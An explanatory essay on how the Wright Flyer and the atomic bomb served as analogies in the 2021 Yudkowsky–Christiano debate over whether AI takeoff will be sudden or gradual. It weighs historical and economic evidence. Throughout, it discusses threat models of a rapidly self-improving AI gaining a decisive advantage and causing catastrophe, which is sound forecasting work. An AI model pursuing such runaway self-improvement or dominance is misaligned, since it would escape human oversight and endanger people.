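# The Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb in the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate on sudden technological jumps

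## What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can reason across as wide a range of fields as humans can, including science. Researchers who expect such AI disagree about its "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Some think takeoff will last years and look like accelerating economic growth, while others think it could take days or hours and begin with little warning.

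Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had one of the longest written arguments on the question in September and October 2021. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AGI to end in disaster and thinks takeoff could be abrupt. Christiano, who had run an alignment team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, expects a more gradual one. Yudkowsky brought up two inventions that seemed to appear suddenly: the Flyer, the aeroplane in which the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and the atomic bomb.

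Christiano forecast AI from the history of other technologies, while Yudkowsky doubted that this history had much bearing on AGI at all. So the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb were not really Yudkowsky's evidence that AGI would also advance in a sudden jump.

### The conversations

The argument began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky read Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and typed objections into a chat channel as he went. Christiano joined about five hours later, and the two continued past midnight. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript in late November. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined the discussion on 21 September. A second transcript, by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, appeared within days of the first. A third, by the same three people, covers the discussion up to 24 September and came out in early December.

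The fourth instalment, *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, appeared on 9 December. In it, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues collected messages from 23 September to 2 October. Gradualism is the view that AI, like most technologies, will improve along fairly smooth trends, with weaker but useful versions coming first.

Yudkowsky makes most of his remarks about the Flyer and the bomb in the first three instalments. In the fourth, much of the discussion of these examples comes from other people. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asks whether the Wright brothers knew something others did not, and presents long thought experiments about nuclear weapons. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answers him. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, summarizes what the Flyer represents to each side. Yudkowsky's longest contribution to that instalment is about Steve Jobs and why Apple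 could not find a successor 90% as good.

### Christiano's test

In "Takeoff speeds", published on 24 February 2018, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is still very powerful and worth a great deal. He expected people to use that earlier AI and invest heavily in improving it, so the world would have changed a lot by the time the incredibly powerful one arrived. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists.

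Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. In the chats he put current growth at 3–4%, which doubles output roughly every twenty years. So the "slow" takeoff in this debate is still far faster than anything in modern economic history.

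Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether estimates of past world output fit the same pattern, with the longer doubling always taking four times as long as the shorter. In one near-exception, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. Kokotajlo did not count this as an exception because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen.

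Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone. He attributes this more to institutions than to technology. Firms can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would change little. He thinks the same holds for housing and much else. Cotra replied that large gains could come in chip design, logistics and manufacturing, where regulators interfere less, and Christiano agreed.

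That exchange shows a weakness in the test, which doesn't separate how fast AI improves from how fast the economy adopts it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily but start from so small a share of the economy that total output hardly changes until AI is nearly transformative. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes a similar but broader objection. A four-year doubling driven by AI would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, but its absence would be weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's, since slow adoption could also explain it.

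### Precursors with 95% of the technology

Yudkowsky agreed that people can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight, but said it is often irrelevant. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wrights built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower.

Yudkowsky rejected the inference that a precursor with 95% of a technology will have at least 10% of its impact. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its inventor's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans, but they have nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the environment. He said he had trouble thinking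 of a clear case in which the inference held.

The two business examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because in markets where customers gather around one winner, a rival can be nearly as good and still end up with almost nothing. Carl Shulman, another participant, made a related point when the group discussed Jobs, saying that winner-take-all markets and scale turn modest differences in ability into huge differences in reward. Amazon's market share is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead its technology was. This only partly helps Christiano, though, since a race to build AGI might also have one winner.

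Chimpanzees are the harder case, and the one Yudkowsky cared about most. Christiano had argued in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it, so useful intermediate systems should appear along the way. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution is still evidence of what is possible. Evolution added relatively few genes to an ape and produced a creature that could do nuclear physics, so he thought small changes to a mind could open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. On 21 September Christiano guessed that the difference between humans and chimpanzees was mostly brain size, or more of the changes already under way in other primates. Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how fast brains should have grown if size were the main factor. Yudkowsky had no such calculation, and the question remained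 unresolved.

Christiano also said that the 95% argument missed his claim, which was that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the dangerous system, only less well or more slowly. He had no strong view about how much of the technology those earlier systems would contain. He applied his claim to "foom", the participants' word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI. If one system can foom in a day, he argued, another could have done it in a month, years earlier, so the slower system would have foomed first.

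Yudkowsky replied by pointing to thresholds, where a small change in a design produces a large change in what it does. His example was the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear reactor. After ten thousand rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks about 22,000-fold, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold, although the factors differ by only a fifth of a percent. Self-improving AI might work like that, with little happening below the threshold and explosive growth just above it.

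In the 21 September conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano made this disagreement nearly quantitative. Both accepted that an AI able to foom in two years would precede one able to foom in two hours. They disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier, giving it time to finish before the faster one arrived. Christiano's rough guess was that the time needed would halve every year, which would put about thirteen years between the two systems. Yudkowsky thought the time might instead drop from "never" to "very soon" over a narrow range. The history of aeroplanes and bombs can't settle the question, since it depends on how self-improvement works.

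### Innovation or industry

Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether AGI would be more like an innovation or like a performance measure for an entire large industry. Christiano accepted this as a fair description of their disagreement, and both used the terms from then on.

An innovation, in this sense, is a particular thing that a small group gets working, while an industry is thousands of people making many small improvements to something customers already pay for. In chip manufacturing, the standard example of an industry, it is very hard to make a chip with transistors 50% better than the leading manufacturer's because so many people have already looked for the easy gains.

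Christiano thinks innovations rarely have large effects when they are new. They start small and grow into industries, and the gains get steadier as more people work on them. He argued that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and, a little less firmly, that the more valuable something promises to be, the more people are already working on it. Together, these claims imply that jumps happen mainly where little effort had gone in before. He attributed the jump in progress with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory taking up a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He applied similar reasoning to the Flyer, which had to get much better before it mattered, but treated the bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible. Deep learning already looked to him like a typical industry, scaling up predictably, so he expected surprises to shrink as spending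 rose.

Yudkowsky accepted that a lot of money might go into AI, but he doubted that it would go to the right place. The decisive work on the Flyer was a small part of all spending on vehicles, and the decisive work on the first reactor and bomb was a small part of all military research. He connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", which is important knowledge that few people have and that gives them an advantage. As he read it, Christiano's forecast requires a world without secrets about AGI, in which everyone knows how to get there and many competitors pursue every profitable step. He allowed that AGI might arrive that way but did not accept this as the default.

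Christiano agrees that a small group can leap ahead in a neglected area, and Yudkowsky agrees that crowded industries often improve smoothly. They disagree about whether the last steps to AGI will happen in a crowded area.

### What history can prove

Christiano bases his forecasts mainly on the past. He said AI would resemble early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels, "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky was predicting that it would resemble nuclear weapons. He asked Yudkowsky to name any other technology with such an abrupt impact. Yudkowsky answered that one could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer.

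When asked about his own reasons, Yudkowsky told Christiano that he feared AGI because he expected it "to be different"; if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would worry about it no more than about those. In the following instalment, Bensinger asked why ship sizes or bridge lengths should bear on whether some unknown algorithm can reason like a scientist. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with the challenge and said he did not think bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with the matter. He said he discussed them partly to untangle his opponents' reasoning on its own terms, partly in case they could show him that it worked, and partly because readers preferred Christiano's way of writing and he had to engage them on those terms. On 1 October, in the last of the four transcripts, he wrote that "AGIs are mostly like AGIs" and that he did not himself "appeal much" to base rates,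 meaning how often something happens in a chosen class of comparable cases.

Yudkowsky's examples of the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb can refute the claim that smooth progress in technology must produce smooth effects, since one counterexample is enough. They cannot show that AGI will arrive suddenly, and for that he relies on human evolution and self-improvement.

Yudkowsky did not always keep to his disclaimer. He told Christiano that technical advances "very very often" come from areas with little investment, and that the technological history he knew was usually about someone departing from the popular approach. A handful of famous inventions cannot support these claims about frequency.

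Several participants defended the use of base rates. Cotra said that comparing AI with bridges requires only that people are trying hard to improve both. Shulman argued that AI beginning to speed up its own development would already be dramatic, and that a huge leap from a single algorithm at the same time would be a separate and unlikely event. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, granted that facts about physics may be of little help in understanding intelligence, but thought history could still show how rare great leaps of insight are and how often people overrate new technologies.

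Shah made the base-rate argument most explicitly. If one technology in twenty had produced a sudden, large effect, he would start at about 5% for a new technology and adjust as he learned the details. Bensinger replied that some details make the starting figure useless, just as someone standing in a bookshop can ignore the fact that most shops sell no books. He argued that AGI belongs in the same category as human intelligence, which has already taken over the world once. Shah agreed that a bomb built on entirely new physics would justify a large revision, but he saw no equivalent in AI because he did not consider the human brain different in kind from existing neural networks. This disagreement is about AI, so a longer list of inventions would not resolve it.

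Because of this disagreement, Yudkowsky and Christiano also differ on what the Flyer represents, as Cotra and later Soares explained. For Yudkowsky, the first flight corresponds to the arrival of AGI, which has not happened yet and needs no impressive forerunner. For Christiano, it corresponds to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew researchers to deep learning. In his view, AI is now in the long period between the first flight and the commercial airliner.

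## The Wright Flyer: a key insight or a neglected field?

Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. Their interest in flight revived in 1896, when Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made many successful glider flights, lost control of a glider and died. Lilienthal steered by shifting his body. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the brothers concluded that this method was poor and possibly fatal. In May 1899, Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to learn more.

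The Wrights built gliders in 1900 and 1901 using published tables of air pressure, and both disappointed them. By NASA's account, the 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift that Lilienthal's data predicted. Part of the error came from the Smeaton coefficient, a number that engineers used to convert wind speed into pressure. The accepted value was 0.005, but the Wrights' flights pointed to about 0.0033. Using the lower value would cut the predicted lift by a third, but the prediction would still be twice what they measured, so they began to doubt Lilienthal's numbers too. They attached a model wing and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel and rode around Dayton to compare the forces on the two, and then built a wind tunnel.

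The tunnel was a wooden box six feet long with a fan blowing air through it. In about two months at the end of 1901, the brothers tested more than 200 surfaces in it, including wings like Lilienthal's and the tandem wings that their best-funded rival, Samuel Langley, preferred. According to the National Park Service's *Wright Brothers National Memorial*, nobody else would have data as extensive or as reliable for at least another decade. The Wrights used the results to design their 1902 glider and, later, the propellers of the Flyer. The glider was also the first aircraft with practical control about all three axes, so a pilot could raise or lower the nose, bank the wings, and turn left or right.

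### What the Flyer could do

The Flyer flew four times on 17 December 1903 at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Conquering the Sky* gives the distances as 120, 175, 200 and 852 feet. The first flight lasted 12 seconds and the fourth lasted 59. A gust of wind then wrecked the machine, which never flew again.

The National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight* credits the Flyer with the first sustained flight that a pilot controlled from on board a powered machine heavier than air. All these qualifications are necessary because gliders had already carried pilots, and Langley's uncrewed steam-powered models had flown much further than the Flyer would.

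| Year | Machine | Longest flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Langley's steam-powered model, no pilot | about 4,200 feet |
| 1902 | Wright glider | 622 feet in 26 seconds |
| 1903 | Flyer | 852 feet in 59 seconds |
| 1904 | Second Flyer | about 5 minutes, circling a field |
| 1905 | Third Flyer | 24 miles in 39 minutes |

Yudkowsky's remark that the Wrights' earlier prototypes were not machines "that flew but 80% slower" is roughly right for powered aircraft. His later, blunter version in the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, "Previous stuff didn't fly", is wrong, because the Wrights had already flown gliders. Three of the four powered flights on 17 December were shorter than their best glide of the year before. The engine let the aircraft keep going without losing height or speed. That is a real threshold, since a machine with slightly too little thrust comes down. But crossing it achieved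 little at first, and the bigger change came over the next two years, when the longest distance flown grew about 150-fold.

Customers were slow to appear even then. The US Army turned down the brothers' offer of a machine in 1905, and the brothers did not fly between October of that year and May 1908, while they looked for buyers. *Relations between Wright Brothers and Smithsonian* (Abbott, 1928) notes that the army eventually became the first military buyer anywhere. The purchase followed trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, that began in 1908. Aircraft became important to armies during the First World War. Airlines took longer, and the DC-3, which entered service in 1936, is usually credited as the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone.

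### Langley's better-funded failure

Langley headed the Smithsonian and was a respected astronomer. After his models flew in 1896, he set out to build one large enough to carry a man, and in 1898 he raised funds, including $50,000 from the War Department, according to the Linda Hall Library. The Wrights spent less than $1,000 of their own money, by the usual estimate.

Langley put much of his effort into the engine. By March 1903 his assistant, Charles Manly, had one that weighed 120 pounds and produced 52 horsepower, while the Flyer's produced 12. On 7 October Manly took the controls, and Langley's machine went straight from its houseboat into the Potomac River. Manly tried again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, but the wings broke and he nearly drowned.

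Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* blames Langley for enlarging his models without allowing for the much greater drag on a full-sized aircraft, and notes that Manly had no flying experience, whereas the Wrights had spent years in full-sized gliders. Langley blamed the launching mechanism. He had already asked for another $25,000, but the army refused. Its final report, quoted in *Rebuilding a Reputation*, concluded that "years of constant work and study by experts" were still needed. The machine would have been hard to fly even if the launch had worked. When pilots tested a rebuilt version with a stronger engine in 1914, they could turn it by only a few degrees.

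Langley's grant rules out the simplest underinvestment explanation, that nobody with money had tried. It also fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that money often goes to the wrong part of a problem. But Christiano's claim is about crowded fields, and aviation in 1903 was far from crowded. It had one government project, some amateurs, and a few wealthy enthusiasts such as Hiram Maxim, who had built a giant steam-powered machine in the 1890s. Langley could spend the field's largest budget on the wrong approach because so few other projects existed to try the right one. With a hundred funded teams, somebody besides the Wrights would probably have started with control.

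### Did the Wrights know a secret?

While reading Christiano's essay in their published conversation, Yudkowsky listed cases where he thought a few ideas had made a great difference, including "the Wright Brothers focusing on stability and building a wind tunnel".

The right word here is "control", not "stability". A stable aircraft tends to return to level flight by itself, and Langley had sought this by setting his wings in a shallow V. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* explains that stability makes it harder for a pilot to change an aircraft's motion, and that the Wrights put control first. Modern engineers have confirmed that the 1903 Flyer was unstable. This correction helps Yudkowsky, because it means the brothers had a different and better idea of the problem than Langley did.

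Bensinger tried to restate both positions on 23 September, in the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published in December. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say the Wrights knew a secret, in Thiel's sense. He thought Christiano might say either that plenty of people could see roughly how to build an aeroplane and the Wrights were just unusually keen to do it, or that there were secrets, but everyone could tell they were "stamp-collecting secrets" that wouldn't make anyone rich. Yudkowsky himself guessed that Christiano would allow for a secret, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless in itself.

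Christiano answered that the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but returned to two general claims about technology, either of which he thought was enough to support his conclusion. He argued that valuable things take a lot of work, so one insight is rarely enough, and that large rewards attract crowds, so somebody has usually found the easy insights already. Two days earlier, in the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he had said that the Flyer's need for so much improvement was closely related to why so few people were working on it.

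The Wrights' lead is good evidence that they knew something important. Nobody else stayed in the air for a full minute until Henri Farman did so in France in November 1907, almost four years after Wilbur's 59 seconds and two years after the Wrights' 39-minute flight. Wilbur sent wind-tunnel results to Octave Chanute, an engineer at the centre of the small world of flying enthusiasts, in January 1902, so hiding data doesn't fully explain the lead. Much of the advantage seems to have come from knowing how to use such data and having learned to fly. The idea that many people could see how to achieve powered flight, which was Bensinger's first guess at Christiano's view, looks wrong, since the army had paid for the leading project and still thought success was years away.

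Christiano's point about the amount of work holds if "valuable" means valuable to armies and airlines, which needed engines, factories and trained pilots. It is weaker for the invention itself. In about five years, two brothers and a mechanic went from gliders to a machine that could fly 24 miles, and most of the industry came afterwards. So a small group can take a technology well past its first demonstration before large investment arrives.

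His point about rewards fits the history less well. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the historian Peter Jakab as saying that people in the 1890s did not take flight seriously as a career for engineers, and that Langley's involvement gave it credibility. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for its article *The Aerodrome Fraud* that Langley's reputation and flying models had persuaded the Wrights that flight was possible. Meanwhile, the War Department thought a flying machine was worth $50,000, and Langley wrote of one carrying "possibly some missiles". This suggests that disbelief kept people out at least as much as a lack of reward did. If so, a field can stay neglected despite a large prize if most experts think nobody can win it. After Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908, competitors multiplied, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel less than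 a year later.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had a more general worry about secrets. He could not see how to give more than a 5% chance to the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected without giving the same chance to countless start-ups with plausible plans to revolutionize their industries. He noted that Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technologies, and he did not think any had come close to achieving them. The same problem existed in 1900, when someone who correctly believed that a secret of flight was waiting to be found would probably have bet on Langley rather than the Wrights.

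### Lighter engines

Flight might have come soon even without the Wrights. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Kokotajlo argued that the main constraint was engines' power-to-weight ratio. He guessed that people would have built flying machines soon after engines matched bird muscles on this measure. A research assistant then collected figures for historical engines, and the first flight did happen at about that point. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade.

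He claimed that better engines make it easier to find a design that works, because crude and inefficient designs become good enough. He did not mean that a stronger engine could make any design fly. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still have failed with an engine 100 times as powerful.

Langley's engine weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. The Flyer's engine weighed roughly 15 pounds per horsepower. Langley had about six times as much power per pound of engine, but his aircraft still crashed into the river. The Wrights' wings and propellers let them fly with an engine that would have been too weak for a cruder aircraft, so their insights must have brought forward the date of powered flight.

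The Wrights may not have brought powered flight forward by much. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in November 1906, which would make the gain about three years, consistent with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade. The gain could be larger, because Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders to French enthusiasts in 1903 and some of them had copied the design. Kokotajlo called the case weak evidence and wanted to know whether other inventions with a counterpart in nature had followed the same pattern.

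If Kokotajlo is right, the history of flight partly supports both sides. Engines improved along a trend, as Christiano would expect, and someone who followed that trend could have had some warning. But the trend still led suddenly to a machine that could stay in the air. Yudkowsky had allowed for forecasts of this kind, where a graph is steady and people know what a nearby point on it means. It is hard to know which point matters, though. Kokotajlo picked bird muscle as his benchmark before he had seen most of the data, but more than a century after the first flight.

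### Which measure to watch

Cotra said that Christiano's view implied smooth progress in measures that large numbers of people were working to improve, such as the cost of travel per mile. It did not imply the same for "height flown", which almost nobody was trying to improve. The Wright Flyer did not change the cost of travel per mile in 1903. Christiano would expect a long lag and a lot of investment before aircraft affected the travel industry, and that is what happened.

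Yudkowsky answered that people can pick a smooth measure after the fact. He had complained of a "hindsightful metric" when Christiano measured progress at the board game Go, and he thought the same mistake was easy to make with the history of flight. He said that anyone could fit the Flyer into a grand story about industry or travel in hindsight, but that people at the time would have had little luck using such a story to predict it.

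This is a fair worry in general but a weak objection to cost per mile. Railways and shipping companies were already competing on cost in 1903, so Cotra did not need hindsight to choose it. But her measure misses too much. It would have shown almost no effect from aircraft by 1918, though they had already changed how armies fought. A technology can matter a great deal before it lowers the average cost of anything, so someone watching only the average would learn of it late.

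Cotra also pressed Yudkowsky on human evolution. If the difference between chimpanzees and humans was largely brain size, she said, he should be more open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. He replied that the Flyer did not need "an unprecedented new kind of steel that floats" to be a new event in the history of travel. It could use familiar materials and still do something that earlier vehicles could not. The Flyer's construction supports him on this, since it was made of wood and cloth and had a modest petrol engine. By the same reasoning, the familiar ingredients in today's AI are not enough to show that the next step will be small.

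### AGI or AlexNet

Christiano thinks AI's first flight has already happened, while Yudkowsky thinks it will be AGI itself. Cotra said that, in Christiano's view, new things first appear as poor, small-scale prototypes and make a big impact only after a lot of investment and research. Her examples of prototypes included the Flyer and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model. On this view, AI's first flight, like the original at Kitty Hawk, was not a huge deal at the time.

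Christiano's leading example of such a prototype was AlexNet. He said that it had changed people's views very quickly, and that later advances had been bigger but much less surprising, and had helped to raise tens of billions of dollars. AlexNet does resemble the Flyer in some ways. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it using a type of network that dated from the 1980s and two graphics cards made for video games. As with the Flyer, the hardware had recently become good enough, and a small team saw what to do with it. But AlexNet won a contest that many groups had entered, with an error rate of about 15% compared with the runner-up's 26%. So, unlike "height flown", the measure on which it produced a jump was one that people were already trying to improve.

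Soares traced the two readings to a disagreement about what AI still lacks. On his account, Christiano thinks researchers already have basically all the fundamental insights they need for AGI and must now do the painstaking work of scaling, while Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing and progress should be quick once somebody finds them. Aviation offers a precedent for Christiano's view, since the Wrights had worked out three-axis control by 1902 and aircraft still use it. But this precedent only shows what happens after the main insight arrives, and can't be used to tell whether AlexNet contained the main insight for AGI.

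Bensinger granted that the first AGI systems will be poor compared with later ones. But he did not see how anyone could know that they would have little impact, since a prototype's quality depends mostly on the physical properties of the technology. The Flyer's first flights were short because its engine could barely keep it in the air and its pilots were still learning to handle it, and neither fact indicates how capable the first AGI would be.

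## The atomic bomb: a jump in power, bought at great cost

The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano than the Wright Flyer because it had huge effects almost at once, while the Flyer changed little when it first worked. American scientists tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and within four weeks American aircraft had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

People who cite the bomb as a sudden jump may mean either of two events. One is a nuclear pile going critical, when its chain reaction begins to sustain itself. The other is the leap in explosive power from the best chemical explosives to the first nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's analogy with self-improving AI is about the pile. Grace (2015) warned in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a post for AI Impacts, that people might half-remember this analogy and take the leap in weapons as a sign that AI will be abrupt too.

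### A pile going critical

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's threshold example, k, determines whether the reaction grows or dies out from one generation of neutrons to the next. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* calls a reaction subcritical when k is below 1, critical when it is exactly 1 and supercritical when it is above 1.

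Uranium also gives off a few neutrons by itself, so the neutron count in a pile below the threshold settles at 1/(1 − k) times the level those neutrons would produce alone. That is 100 times at a k of 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999, while at a k of 1 the count keeps rising.

Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court at the University of Chicago, using almost 400 tons of graphite and about 40 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky retold the test of 2 December 1942, after the team had finished layer 57. A colleague pulled out the last control rod in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, once at a point Fermi had marked in advance. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would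 keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, k had reached 1.0006, and the pile was producing about half a watt. Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

Yudkowsky rightly drew the lesson that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. Fermi was not surprised, because he could measure how close the pile was to the threshold and knew what would happen there. There is no agreed equivalent of k for AI. Yudkowsky also admitted that the analogy was inexact, because a chain reaction repeats the same event, while a self-improving AI would have to find a new improvement each time.

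The pile also partly supports Christiano's argument that slow self-improvement would come before fast self-improvement. At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second. In a bomb, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. The slow chain reaction came two years and seven months before the fast one, but it did little to prepare the world because Fermi's team kept it small and secret.

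### Seven thousand years of progress

The relative effectiveness factor measures an explosive's power per kilogram compared with TNT. In another post on the same day, Grace (2015) illustrated its history with tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Explosive power per kilogram had doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times at once. At the earlier rate of at least 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken at least 6,000 years.

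AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later raised the figure to about 7,000 years. It compares Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, with hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before it. Fat Man weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, about 4,500 times its own weight.

The leap in power was enormous by any count, but the exact number of years deserves little weight, because the old trend was nearly flat and depends heavily on where gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene sit on the graph. AI Impacts tried other ways of fitting the trend and still got more than 3,000 years.

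The leap came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Splitting one uranium atom releases about 200 million electron volts, according to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). A molecule of TNT weighs about as much as a uranium atom and releases about ten electron volts. Uranium can therefore yield about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram, and Grace noted that there are no alternatives in between in nature. Fat Man fell far short of this ratio because plutonium made up only a few kilograms of its weight, and most of the plutonium did not split. By 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful per kilogram as TNT.

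Grace argued that criticality explains almost none of this leap. Physicists learned only after the discovery of fission, in December 1938, that concentrating uranium mattered. If nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually from then until 1945, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of progress at the old rate. Christiano gave the chain reaction a larger role in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018), arguing that the need for one makes it hard to save money by building a weaker bomb.

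Grace and Christiano can both be right, because they have different timescales in mind. A few weak nuclear bombs in 1943 would make no visible difference on a graph that begins in the year 800, but they would have warned the Japanese government. The shorter timescale matters more for AI, because that debate is largely about whether people will get a few years' warning.

### Power per dollar

AI Impacts also asked whether the bomb made explosive power cheaper. Some theories of gradual progress predict smooth change in cost much more firmly than smooth change in power per kilogram.

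| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more early atomic bomb | $16,800 |
| First nine atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 weapons in a recent US plan | $400 |

AI Impacts concluded that the first bombs may not have been an improvement in cost, though the evidence is thin. The $16,800 figure rests on an anecdote. Before take-off, an admiral asked the pilot who carried Fat Man what the bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the cost of turning them into bombs, which makes conventional weapons look cheaper than they were.

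Uranium bombs probably cost much more than the pilot's figure. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) estimated that running the uranium plants cost about $97 million per bomb, excluding construction. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13,000 tons, so the cost was about $100,000 per ton at AI Impacts' conversion rate.

Yudkowsky expected this kind of argument. In a discussion on 21 September 2021, which Christiano and colleagues published, he asked whether Christiano would "perhaps care to write off the atomic bomb too". He said some graph would surely make nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially if it showed destruction per unit of the whole industry's spending instead of destruction per bomb. AI Impacts had already more or less produced the numbers for that graph.

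Cost is reasonable to measure because governments have limited budgets, but the cost per ton of explosives doesn't reflect how much damage one aircraft can do. The atomic bomb let a single aircraft do damage that had previously taken hundreds. A planner in 1944 who watched only the cost per ton would have had no warning of Hiroshima.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

Christiano replied that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought a significant improvement in destruction per dollar would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was "practically outspending the whole rest of the world" on weapons. He then corrected himself, putting America's share of global munitions spending at about 35% and the project's share of munitions spending at a couple of percent.

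Ord puts the cost of the Manhattan Project up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, which was about 0.75% of one year's American output. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $20 billion in 1996 dollars. The same share of the economy in 2021 as in Ord's estimate would have been roughly $175 billion, so "tens of billions" understates the effort.

Christiano gave no source for the 35%, but his figure of a couple of percent is plausible. The war cost the United States $296 billion in the dollars of the time, and the project cost about 0.6% of that, or nine days of war spending. Americans spent three times as much on tanks as on the atomic bomb. The project would make up 2% of munitions spending if munitions accounted for just under a third of the cost of the war.

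Yudkowsky can point out that the decisive work took only a small share of the military budget. Christiano can answer that no small group could have paid for that work or hired the 125,000 people employed on it at its peak.

The bomb fits poorly with the underinvestment explanation because the field was not neglected. According to Ord, all five major powers in the war tried to build one. The United States spent only about $15 million in the first three years, but its spending then rose more than a hundredfold before anyone had a weapon. Unlike the technologies in Christiano's forecast, the bomb had no weaker version that anyone could use in the meantime. The government paid for it because physicists said it would probably work.

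Christiano called the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible, describing it as a case where someone can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This is a fair account of how unusual the project was, but in giving it Christiano also concedes that heavy spending does not guarantee smooth progress when buyers will pay for a finished product they have never seen.

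### Insight and grind

Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", where talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and labour produce steady progress. Most of the money went on grind. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that some 80% went on plants producing uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% on the design laboratory at Los Alamos. He suggested that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. In his view, Germany came nowhere near a bomb mainly because it never reached the industrial stage.

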